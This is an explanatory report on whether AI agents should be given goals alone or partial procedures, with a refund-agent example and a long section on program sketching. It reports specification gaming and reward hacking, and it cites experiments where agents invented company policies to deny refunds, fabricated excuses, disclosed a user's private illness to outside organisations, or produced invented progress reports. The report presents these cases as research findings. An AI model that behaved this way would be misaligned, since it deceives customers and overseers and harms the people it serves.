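# Specifying tasks to AI agents as partial procedures rather than goals alone

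## Goals, procedures and what lies between

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly using tools, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. It takes an action, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action until it judges the task done or reaches a limit, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Wickham (2026), in *What is an agent?*, divides the tools into read tools, which let the agent observe the world, and write tools, which let it change the world. An agent with write tools can pay out money, delete files and email strangers, so a badly worded task can do damage before anyone reads the agent's final answer.

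Anyone who assigns a task must decide how much of the method to specify. A *goal specification* states only a result to reach or a score to raise. A complete script lists every action in order. A *partial procedure* lies between them. It fixes some actions, or their order, and leaves marked choices to the agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws a related distinction between workflows, in which prewritten code directs the model, and agents, in which the model directs its own process, and a partial procedure has features of both.

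### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A language model's policy is implicit in its trained parameters and the instructions it receives. (To avoid confusion, this report calls a shop's returns policy its "refund rules".) A *trajectory* is the full sequence of an agent's actions and their results during one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

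A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did, and training adjusts the agent's policy to increase it. The number rarely captures everything its designer cares about. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug across a room. The designer wants the mug in the right place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken, but can only write down a formula that penalises slowness and misplacement and encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects. That formula is a *proxy*, the measure used to score the agent as distinct from what the designer values.

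Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call a reward misspecified when r̃ fails to preserve the order in which r\* ranks the possible outputs. A proxy that scores every output ten points too high does no harm, because the best output still comes first. The harm starts when the proxy ranks one output higher and the designer prefers another, since training then pushes the agent towards the wrong one. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Wang and colleagues explain that a high proxy score tends to go with real quality early in training. Further optimisation drives the agent towards unusual outputs, of which the proxy's designers had few examples, and there the proxy score and real quality diverge.

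### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated task or measure in a way that defeats what its author wanted. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the measure is a reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, includes two robot cases that show how it happens.

In the first, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, and the arm instead earned the reward by flipping the block over, which left the bottom face on top. A fuller description of the result would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and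 colleagues note that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

In the second case, a simulated hand was trained to grasp an object using the judgments of a person watching through a camera, rather than a formula of that kind. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the person as if it had grasped the object. The proxy was how the scene looked from one angle.

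A list of steps such as "Grip the red block, lift it, move it over the blue one, let go" would have ruled out the flip. It might not have helped with the hand, because a person watching through the same camera would still have had to judge whether the fingers had closed. A required step protects against gaming only if a person or a program can tell whether the agent carried it out.

Specifying a procedure can also rule out good solutions that nobody foresaw. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the ingenuity that flipped the block also produced Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. If those experts had written AlphaGo a procedure beforehand, it probably would not have included Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues place flipped blocks and brilliant moves on one spectrum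 and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. Specification gaming is also not limited to toy robots. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found it in every language model they tested.

### One agent, three instructions

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's refund rules, issue refunds, send a replacement, pass a case to an employee, and write to the customer. This is an ordinary use of agents, and Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising areas for them.

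The owner might give the agent only the goal *resolve requests so that customers rate the service highly*. The agent could then refund everybody, including a customer who returns a coat after wearing it all winter. Ratings would go up, but the shop would lose money. In the notation above, r̃ ranks the undeserved refund above a polite refusal, while r\* ranks it below.

Changing an agent's goal from good ratings to profit may replace overly generous refunds with almost none. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and maximise its profits. The researchers neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and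 some invented company policies to avoid processing returns. The simulation also charged agents for the text they generated, and some came to dismiss most refund requests without review.

In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), a simulated user told six assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the deadline for claims had passed. Fable 5.1 learned of the user's mother's illness from a private email, disclosed it to five organisations and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up excuses for why the user could not complete the bank's identity checks. The user's instruction included the words "I don't care what it takes", which comes close to inviting this behaviour, so the test is poor evidence about goals stated more calmly. The assistants also differed in how often they sent messages, with Grok 4.7 sending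 187 in 15 simulated days and Opus 5.5 sending eight in twelve simulated weeks.

At the other extreme, the shop's owner could write a complete script: *look up the order; if delivery was within the last 30 days, refund the price; otherwise send the standard refusal.* This leaves the agent no room to be generous about worn coats. But a customer whose new heater catches fire on day 31 also gets the standard refusal, because the owner didn't consider heaters when writing the script. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns engineers against both hard-coding this sort of brittle logic into an agent's instructions and writing guidance too vague to give the model anything concrete to go on.

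A partial procedure for the same job might run:

1. Look up the order.
2. Check the request against the refund rules.
3. Choose a refund, a replacement or escalation to an employee.
4. Do not refund more than $100 without an employee's approval.
5. Send the customer a confirmation.

Item 3 is a *choice point*, a place in the procedure where the agent decides. Item 4 limits that decision, and together they give the agent *bounded discretion*. The bare goal allows every policy, the script allows exactly one, and the partial procedure allows some but not others. For example, the partial procedure rules out paying without checking the order but allows referring the burnt heater case to a human.

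Steps can also be a proxy, so the agent can complete them and still go wrong. It might look up the order, open the refund rules, and then refund $95 to whoever asks, regardless of the rules, because its instructions or training still favour happy customers. The trajectory would contain every item on the list, but the check in item 2 would have had no effect on the choice in item 3. Rudner and Toner describe the human equivalent: managers who want staff to understand a subject require them to attend a yearly training session, which the staff sit through and mostly ignore.

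### Stating, scoring and enforcing

How a task is stated, how the agent is scored, and whether software enforces the steps can each change independently, but people arguing about goals and procedures often confuse them.

The statement is the text the agent receives, and its wording matters even when nothing else changes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running and deploying software. Agents acted on the wrong target, or on too many targets, mainly because the instruction left the target open. They could recover from loose wording about what to do as long as only one target fitted. The easiest remedy the paper offers users is to name the exact resource, which adds no steps and leaves the agent just as free to choose its method. Clearer goals may therefore be enough in some cases that seem to require procedures.

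Developers score agents in training to shape the policy, and in testing only to measure performance. Anthropic sketches how a developer might test a support agent on a refund. One check is whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed in the end state. Another is whether the trajectory includes an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation. A rubric covers empathy and clarity. The developer doesn't have to show the agent any of these criteria. They could give the agent only the goal and score the steps, or give it detailed steps and score only the result. If instructions and scoring are combined carelessly, an agent can follow its instructions and still fail. In Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents, some tests assumed that a script would be in a particular place that the task had never mentioned.

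The mismatch has more lasting effects in training. Wang and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on a checkable final answer, a careful derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning earn the same reward. An agent trained this way may later receive a very thorough procedure, but its training never rewarded it for following one.

A procedure is *advisory* when it is text the agent may depart from, and *enforced* when software outside the agent imposes it. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave language models identical business procedures in both forms. In the advisory form, the prompt contained the whole procedure, and the model could read ahead, reorder the steps or leave some out. In the enforced form, a server released one step at a time and moved on only after the model reported an output. Schabert and Peters write that under enforcement the model's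 autonomy covers only the current step. It cannot consult later steps or make up for a mistake in the procedure, so the burnt heater becomes a problem again if the procedure's author forgot to include escalation.

Most systems today treat specifications as advisory text for the agent to read, as *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) observes. The paper proposes that agents should only suggest actions or suggest that a task is complete, with outside software deciding what takes effect. Even in that design, requirements that are ambiguous, subjective or impossible to verify remain advisory. For example, a payment system can refuse any refund over $100, whether or not the prompt mentions the limit, but it cannot block a $95 refund on the grounds that the customer did not deserve it.

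### The question and four answers to it

The central questions are whether giving an agent a partial procedure, rather than a goal alone, makes it less likely to satisfy the wording of a task while missing its purpose, and how much the procedure reduces the agent's capability. There are four main positions, and a developer can combine some of them.

One approach is to state the goal well and leave the method open. Its supporters argue that capable models find good methods by themselves, and Anthropic reports that smarter models already need less prescriptive engineering. Supporters of partial procedures would fix the steps that matter and let the agent use its judgment only at choice points, within limits. A third approach keeps the goal and adds rules about the order of actions, such as no payment before an identity check, without specifying the other steps. A fourth rewards the agent during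 training for sound steps, either in addition to or instead of a good result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for rewarding steps comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a grader can check each line separately, and it does not show that such rewards would expose an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

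## The case for stating the goal and leaving the method open

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says a developer should often "describe the destination rather than every step". It also says the prompt should cover what a good result looks like, which constraints apply, what evidence is available and what the final answer should contain, which is more than a bare goal such as *resolve requests so that customers rate the service highly*. Supporters of this approach can accept that agents game badly stated goals. They would respond by stating the result more carefully and checking it better, because they expect a capable agent to choose its steps at least as well as the person writing the prompt would.

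### Unknown methods and unforeseen cases

People who write a procedure can only include methods they know. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to prefer general instructions to prescriptive steps, on the grounds that its model Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". OpenAI warns that process instructions left over from older prompts can narrow GPT-5.5's search for a solution. In the online shop, an agent that must begin with the customer's own order may never search for other complaints about the same heater. An agent that chooses its own method might find a dozen and alert an employee to a dangerous product.

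Anthropic and OpenAI have some evidence from their own products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic deleted over 80% of that prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs and reduced the text the model processed by 41–66%.

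These figures are weaker support than they look. The leaner prompts OpenAI describes have fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions, but not necessarily fewer steps. Anthropic moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that the agent loads when it needs them, so some of the procedure was kept. An unchanged score shows that the deleted text was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the agent found a better method without it. Neither result comes from comparing a stated goal with an enforced procedure.

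Anthropic's account is more convincing on unforeseen cases. In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. Older models wrote so many incorrect comments that Anthropic accepted this rule, even though it would sometimes be wrong, for example in very complex code. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks for code that matches the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. This describes a property of the result, and it works in a heavily commented file as well as in one with no comments.

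Stating the purpose of a rule has a similar effect. One of Anthropic's examples replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. A model that knows about the speech engine can also avoid tables and web addresses, even though the original rule didn't mention them.

Procedures can go out of date even when the task stays the same, because the models change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of work) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors and more sensitive to those in skill files. An outdated procedure may therefore do more harm than it did when models followed it less closely, and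 the guide strongly recommends auditing old skill files.

Leaving the method open also leaves more for the agent to guess. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) compares the prompt to a map and the work to the territory. Where the two differ, the model has to act on its best guess of what the user wants. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* guessed in this way, and some acted on the wrong target.

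### The cost of writing procedures

Writing a good procedure takes an expert's time, and so does each revision. A check on the result lasts longer because it stays the same while the instructions shrink or change with each model. OpenAI's method for shortening a prompt, for example, is to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same evaluations after each removal. On this argument, an expert's time is better spent deciding what counts as a correct refund than writing down how to reach one.

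Vendors make larger claims about the labour saved. OpenAI's marketing page *GPT‑6 Astra* states that most AI systems require businesses to redesign workflows before they deliver value, and that Astra changes this. Supporting this claim would require comparing the hours spent on procedures with the hours spent on checks, and the answer probably differs from task to task. Anthropic suggests giving agents rubrics for matters of taste, such as what makes a programming interface well designed, but writing such a rubric also takes an expert. Sometimes the step is much quicker to write than the criterion. The shop's owner can write "get approval above $100" in a few seconds, but might need weeks to define a fair refund.

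### The Bitter Lesson

The historical argument comes from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" beat the alternatives in the long run by a wide margin. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones.

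One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game's structure, and Sutton recalls that they were dismayed and "were not good losers". He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover that complexity, not what people have already discovered.

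Newer language models can also need less supporting software. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with helper tools. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids.

In *A Better Lesson* (2019), published within days of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the celebrated successes of learning also depend on human design. Image-recognition networks of the time worked because people had built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Making a network learn this from scratch would have taken far more computation. Brooks argued that human knowledge had moved from the rules of the task to the architecture of the network.

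I have a different reservation about applying Sutton's lesson to agent instructions, which is that the lesson concerns capability. In chess, checkmate is exactly what the designer wants, so more search can only help. A refund agent's score is a proxy for what the designer wants, and more search may find better ways to exploit it.

### What the AI companies advise

In 2024, Anthropic's *Be clear & direct* still advised developers to use numbered steps to help ensure Claude carried out a task to their standards. The current guide keeps numbered steps for cases where their order or completeness matters. Its preference for general instructions appears among its tips on how models reason, so it doesn't automatically extend to every action an agent takes.

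OpenAI's advice has moved in the same direction. OpenAI tells developers using GPT-5.5 to reduce or remove step-by-step guidance "unless the product requires that path". GPT-5.6 can infer more of the user's goal, so developers often don't need to prescribe every step, but they should still supply hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, asks developers to specify the outcome and the decisions that need the user's input. Its sample prompt has the agent stop before irreversible or destructive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* quotes a simpler rule for ordinary ChatGPT users: "Describe a process when the process itself matters."

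Google is more cautious. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide*, for Gemini models that reason before answering, recommends starting with the preferred outcome and adding explicit steps if the first attempt fails. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, which covers Gemini 3, advises that complex agents often need specific instructions on how to reason, plan and act. It includes a nine-part template that has the agent consider policy rules, prerequisites and the order of operations before it acts. Google's researchers found that the template improved performance on tests in which an agent must follow complicated rules while dealing with a user, which is close to the refund agent's job. However, the template prescribes only how the agent should deliberate and leaves the decision to the agent.

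The advice also depends on the size of the model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article whose author captured Claude Code's system prompts, found that the prompt for Opus 4.8 had fallen from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on. The smaller models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still received 2,094 words with every rule intact. Advice for Fable 5 may therefore not apply to a shop that uses a small, cheap model to handle refunds.

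All of these guides are meant to produce better answers, lower cost and fewer needless interruptions. They are reasonable evidence that detailed steps can make a strong model's work worse, but they don't compare how often agents game a goal with how often they game a procedure.

### Describing what should hold at the end

Software engineers have long separated what a program should achieve from how it does so. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a programmer can ask for all March orders above $100, and the database software works out how to find them. Engineers call this style *declarative*, as opposed to *imperative* code, which lists the steps to carry out.

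The computer scientist Tony Hoare formalized the idea in 1969. In a modern version of his notation, {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. A script gives the agent C, whereas a goal specification gives it P and Q and lets it find C.

It is easy to write a Q that is too weak. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and Q requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies Q. Q must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Any program that meets both conditions sorts the list correctly, so nobody needs to inspect its method.

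Few office tasks can be fully specified in two lines, so supporters of stated goals combine several remedies. One is to name the shortcuts that do not count. Anthropic offers a prompt for coding agents that forbids hard-coding values to fit particular test inputs and explains that tests verify the solution rather than define it. The prompt also gives the agent an honest alternative, which is to report that a test is wrong or the task is infeasible. The warning against shortcuts is advisory, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

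*Acceptance criteria* are the conditions that work must meet before it counts as finished. OpenAI's example for a customer-service agent has four: the agent decides eligibility from the available policy and account data; it completes any permitted action before it replies; its answer includes the completed actions, a message to the customer and anything that blocked progress; and if evidence is missing, it asks for the smallest missing item. The second criterion sets the order of actions, so even this example of an outcome-first prompt contains a little procedure.

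Hidden tests protect against an agent that fits its work to the checks. If a coding agent can see twenty test inputs, it can write a program that stores the twenty expected answers and fails on everything else. Hidden tests will catch this if their inputs differ from the visible ones, but they won't catch a mistake that the author made in both sets.

Checking the final state means inspecting the database or bank account itself, not relying on the agent's report of what it did. Agents can do some of this checking themselves. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to compare each claim in a progress report with a tool result nearly eliminated invented reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends using separate copies of the model as verifiers, since they tend to do better than a model criticising its own work.

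### The refund agent with a better goal

With these remedies, the shop's owner could replace the goal of high ratings with this:

*Resolve each refund request so that the shop puts faulty orders right and does not pay undeserved claims. A case is finished when:*

- *the refund rules and the order record support the decision, and the case note names the rule and the facts;*
- *the shop's systems show any refund or replacement that the decision calls for;*
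- *the message to the customer describes accurately what the shop has done;*
- *an employee has received the file, if the rules do not cover the case.*

*Do not refund more than $100 without an employee's approval, give the customer a reason that is not in the rules, or ask for a good rating.*

A program outside the agent compares every refund with the order and any approval. Each week, an employee also checks twenty randomly chosen closed cases against a rubric the agent has not seen.

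A refund for the coat worn all winter now fails the first criterion, even if it pleases the customer. The burnt heater goes to an employee, provided the agent recognises that the rules for unwanted goods do not cover a fire. The ban on reasons outside the rules is meant to prevent invented policies like those Soltes and Jung saw in their vending-machine experiment. The agent may still start by looking up the order, searching for similar complaints, or asking the customer for a photograph.

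The $100 limit appears here and in the partial procedure, so the two approaches overlap. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends something stricter than either. Its suggested text tells the agent to prepare a payment request and leaves a person to release the payment. Anthropic adds that the text does not enforce anything, and that a person should approve every call to a tool that can move money. So even the companies that favour open methods prescribe a step when a mistake would be expensive. If the shop wants the agent to pay refunds itself, it should leave out the ban on payments but keep the human approval.

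### What an outcome check leaves out

The main objection to leaving the method open is that an outcome check covers only what it measures. If Vals AI had scored its assistants solely on whether the £350 came back, Fable 5.1's disclosure of a mother's illness to five organisations would not have affected its score. The shop has the same problem with an agent that refunds $95 to everyone. Each payment matches an order and falls below the limit, so it passes the program's check. The employee who reads twenty cases may notice, unless the agent has written a plausible note for each. The research organisation Ought concluded that overseers should supervise the process an AI system follows as well as its results.

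Supporters of stated goals can reply that an agent may also complete any step of a procedure without serving its purpose, for example by opening the refund rules and then ignoring them. Each step may therefore give the agent another proxy to satisfy and the procedure's author another chance to overlook something.

The reply is right about steps that call for judgement, but it is much weaker for a step that software can verify exactly, such as an employee's approval before a large payment. An outcome check can also look for the approval, but if it runs at the end of the task, the payment has already gone out.

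## The case for partial procedures: program sketching

The owner of the online shop knows in advance that an employee must approve a large refund before the shop pays it. Supporters of partial procedures think authors should write this kind of knowledge into the task and leave the agent only the decisions nobody can make in advance.

The clearest technical form of this idea is *program sketching*, a way of writing software that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s. The programmer writes a program with gaps, called *holes*, and separately states what the finished program must do. A search program, called the solver, then fills the holes.

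### Programs with holes

Solar-Lezama (2012) observes in *Program sketching* that programmers often know the general form of a solution but find the details hard to get right. One example is a trick for finding the rightmost 0 in a binary number with very few instructions. A programmer may remember that the trick adds a constant, flips some bits and combines two numbers with a bitwise "and", but forget the constants. They can write `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where each `??` is a hole, and the solver fills the holes with 0 and 1 in less than a second.

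The solver also needs a correctness condition, often a slow but obvious program for the same job. Here, that program checks the bits one at a time until it finds a 0. The solver has to make the fast program agree with the slow one on every input.

Each hole takes a whole number, but the number can stand for another kind of choice. For example, a hole that takes 0 or 1 can represent a choice between two statements. A hole is therefore a choice point, and its permitted values limit what the solver can choose. The language also has a `reorder` block, in which the programmer lists some statements and leaves their order to the solver. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) mention ALisp, an earlier related language in which a learning agent settles the open choices by trial and error.

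### How the solver fills the holes

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues write the problem as

∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

Here P is the slow reference program, S is the sketch, x is an input and c is a set of values for the holes. The solver must find one c that works for every x. A University of Washington course page, *Theory* (2026), gives an example in which the programmer forgets the "for every". The programmer asks for a constant c such that c·x = x + x, and the solver returns c = 0 and x = 0. The equation holds, but the programmer wanted c = 2. The course page calls this "a correct answer to the wrong question", and it is a simple case of specification gaming by a program that has no aims of its own.

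Testing every input is usually impossible, since a single 32-bit number already has more than four billion values. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* gets around this by dividing the work between a proposer and a checker:

1. Start with one input, chosen at random.
2. The proposer looks for hole values that give the right answer on every input collected so far. If there are none, the sketch has no solution and the search stops.
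3. The checker looks for an input on which the completed program gives a wrong answer. If there is none, the program is finished.
4. Otherwise, the checker adds that input, the *counterexample*, to the collection, and the proposer tries again.

Suppose the sketch is f(x) = x\*h1 + h2, with holes h1 and h2, and the required behaviour is x + x + x + 5. The first input is x = 0.

| Round | Inputs so far | Proposed program | Checker's answer |
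|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | h1 = 0, h2 = 5, so f(x) = 5 | x = 1: 8 expected, 5 given |
| 2 | 0, 1 | h1 = 3, h2 = 5, so f(x) = 3x + 5 | no counterexample |

At x = 0 the first term is 0, so h2 must be 5, but h1 can be anything, and the proposer can choose 0. The counterexample x = 1 requires h1 + 5 = 8, so h1 must be 3. The checker then confirms that 3x + 5 equals x + x + x + 5 for every x.

The method is only practical if a few inputs are enough to rule out all the wrong programs. Solar-Lezama presents this as an empirical hypothesis and concedes that it fails for some sketches, but it holds for many useful ones. For example, the Washington course has a sketch of a function that returns the sign of a number. The sketch has five holes, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 243 ways to fill it. The solver finds the right one in three rounds.

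### Turning weak tests into strong ones

Suppose a shop charges 3x + 5 to post a parcel of x kilos. The owner asks a coding agent to write the function and supplies twenty test parcels but no checker. Without a sketch, the agent can store the expected answers in a lookup table, and a long enough table will pass any finite number of tests.

The sketch x\*h1 + h2 has no room for a table. Two test parcels with different weights a and b give two equations:

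a·h1 + h2 = f(a)

b·h1 + h2 = f(b)

Subtracting one from the other gives h1 = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), and h2 follows. Only one program in the sketch passes both tests, and it charges the right price for every parcel. Without the sketch, no finite number of tests would have been enough.

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this for programs. They count the programs that fit all the examples but violate the specification, and show that this number cannot fall when the programmer allows more programs, because the larger set still contains every wrong program in the smaller one. They also note that the solver needs no examples if the set contains a single function, although most problems then have no solution in the set. If the set contains every possible function, some problems require every input as an example.

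Both effects appear in one of their test problems, in which a tool had to find a statement that stays true throughout a loop. The tool failed when it could use only equations, because no combination of equations was enough. When it could also compare numbers by size, it succeeded in 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds. With full integer arithmetic, it needed 88 rounds and 68 seconds. Every round except the last produces a wrong program that passes all the tests collected so far, so the extra freedom led the tool to produce dozens more of these wrong programs.

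However, the theorem counts only wrong programs, and a restriction can also remove correct ones. It is harder to determine whether restricting an agent's policies makes a flawed reward safe.

### One test, or the wrong outline

The sketch does not help if there are too few tests. With the single test x = 0 and no checker, f(x) = 5 passes, and the shop charges $5 to post a 20-kilo parcel. The sketch reduces the number of tests needed from infinitely many to two, but the author still has to supply both.

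A wrong outline is worse, because it can make a wrong answer look well supported. Suppose the carrier actually charges x² + 5. The tests x = 0 and x = 1 require prices of 5 and 6, so the solver returns f(x) = x + 5, the only program in the sketch that passes both. At two kilos, this program charges 7 instead of 9. Two tests are enough only if the price is a straight line, as the author assumed. Without a checker, the owner wouldn't discover the error until the carrier's bill arrived. A checker would return x = 2 as a counterexample, and the proposer would then report that the sketch has no solution.

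Solar-Lezama reports that programmers make mistakes of this kind. In a sketch for reversing a linked list, many might forget to include the empty value among the options for a hole, which leaves the sketch with no solution. Finding the mistake can be harder than debugging an ordinary program, because there is no concrete program to run. The usual remedy is to widen the sketch so that it allows more programs. Padhi and colleagues automate this by running several copies of a tool in parallel, some searching narrow sets of programs and some searching wide ones, and taking the first solution. This made all five tools they tested more reliable, but it depends on a checker to reject wrong answers from the narrow copies.

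Writing the outline also takes time. Solar-Lezama found sketching a poor match for linked data structures because they needed a lot of routine code before the solver could start. Solar-Lezama also acknowledges not measuring how much sketching improves programmers' productivity, so the paper does not show whether an expert's time is better spent on outlines or on checks.

### How far the search can go

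The best-known result concerns AES, a standard method of encryption. Fast versions of AES replace much of the algebra with lookup tables, which programmers normally generate with a separate program. Solar-Lezama and colleagues wrote the surrounding code and left the tables as holes. The solver had to find 32,768 unknown bits, and the number of ways to set them has almost 10,000 digits. The solver succeeded after 655 rounds, spending 13 minutes proposing candidates and 66 minutes checking them. The finished code was less than 10% slower than a version experts had optimised by hand, and over 900 times faster than the reference program.

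The search took so many rounds because each input revealed only a few of the table's entries. In a smaller experiment, every entry in a table for adding two 4-bit numbers was a hole, and the solver needed every possible input. A hole that can hold a whole table therefore brings back the problem the sketch was meant to solve.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues also measured how the search changes when the programmer specifies more of the method. The task was to count the 1s in a 16-bit number by repeatedly shifting the bits and adding them in groups. In each step, two *masks* select which bits to add.

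| What the programmer added to the sketch | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 1,594 |
| The first shift is 1, and each later shift is a multiple of the one before | 29 | 22 |
| The two masks in each step are the same | 16 | 178 |
| The number of steps, equal masks and every shift | 10 | 2.6 |

The hint about shifts made the search about 70 times faster but hardly changed the number of rounds. The hint about masks saved less time but halved the number of rounds, and with it the number of wrong programs that passed the tests so far. Saving time matters less as computers improve, as Sutton would predict. Needing fewer rounds is a better argument for outlines, because a faster search through an unrestricted set of programs would only find the lookup table sooner.

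*Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) applied the method to programs in which several threads (parallel strands of execution) change the same data. One sketch, for a queue that works without locks, came from a university exam question that fewer than 30% of students had answered correctly. The sketch allowed about 100 million programs, and the solver found a correct one after ten rounds, which took about 50 minutes.

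The solver could also show that a task was impossible as sketched. A textbook problem asks whether a certain method of removing items from a list can work with one lock instead of two. After seven rounds and 100 seconds, the solver showed that none of the roughly 1,000 programs in the sketch would work.

These guarantees cover only the cases checked. For the queue, Jones and colleagues had to check more than two threads, or more than one operation per thread, to get programs that also worked for larger numbers of threads and operations. With smaller checks, the solver could return a queue that met the correctness condition as written but failed in normal use. Many of Solar-Lezama's programs for whole-number arithmetic were checked only for inputs from 0 to 8, and a person had to read them to find that they were correct in general.

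### Language models as hole fillers

Researchers still use solvers to fill the holes in sketches. Egolf and Tripakis (2026) use sketches with a counterexample-guided search, and note that a sketch usually still allows infinitely many programs. A language model can propose the candidate programs instead. Programmers already use coding assistants this way when they write a function's name, inputs and surrounding code and ask the model for the body. The model can fill holes far too large for a solver, and the programmer can describe them in ordinary English.

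The solver offered two guarantees. A program that passed the checker was correct on every input the checker covered, and a report of "no solution" meant that no way of filling the sketch's holes would work. A language model cannot give the second guarantee, because it doesn't search every possible way of filling them. If it fails to fill a hole, the sketch may be wrong or the model may have missed the answer. The first guarantee still holds if the developer keeps a checker, and recent research has tried several kinds.

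*Proof tools* come closest to the original. In *TrustedCode* (2026), a language model translates Python programs into the language of Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. If a proof fails, the system attempts up to ten repairs. The model also writes the formal specification, and the paper lists a mismatch between the specification and the Python program as a possible error, in which case a valid proof would prove the wrong thing.

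*Confirmation by the user* addresses that weakness. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) presents Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers. Astrogator states the user's intent in a formal, English-like language. Once the user confirms that the statement matches what they meant, the system verifies the model's code against it. The user still has to notice anything the statement leaves out.

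*Partial checks* are weaker but easier to apply. *BRIDGE* (George, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) accepts a program if it passes a set of tests and the built-in checks of Lean, a language for writing proofs. Lean's checks establish, among other things, that the program always finishes. The paper describes this standard as stricter than ordinary tests but no substitute for full verification. For example, a lookup table containing the expected test answers could always finish and pass every test.

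In these three systems the model writes whole programs rather than small pieces of a program that a person has outlined. They therefore provide evidence about checkers, but don't show how much an outline would add. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025) comes closer to answering that question by varying how much information the model receives about a problem before it writes verified code.

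Two precautions would preserve more of what a sketch provides. The first is to have software insert the model's text into the holes and reject any other change. Otherwise the model can rewrite the surrounding code or the tests. The second is to keep the holes narrow. If the postage function has holes only for two numbers, a language model can't fill them with a lookup table, any more than a solver could. But if the hole is the whole body of the function, the model can fill it with twenty `if` statements, one for each test parcel.

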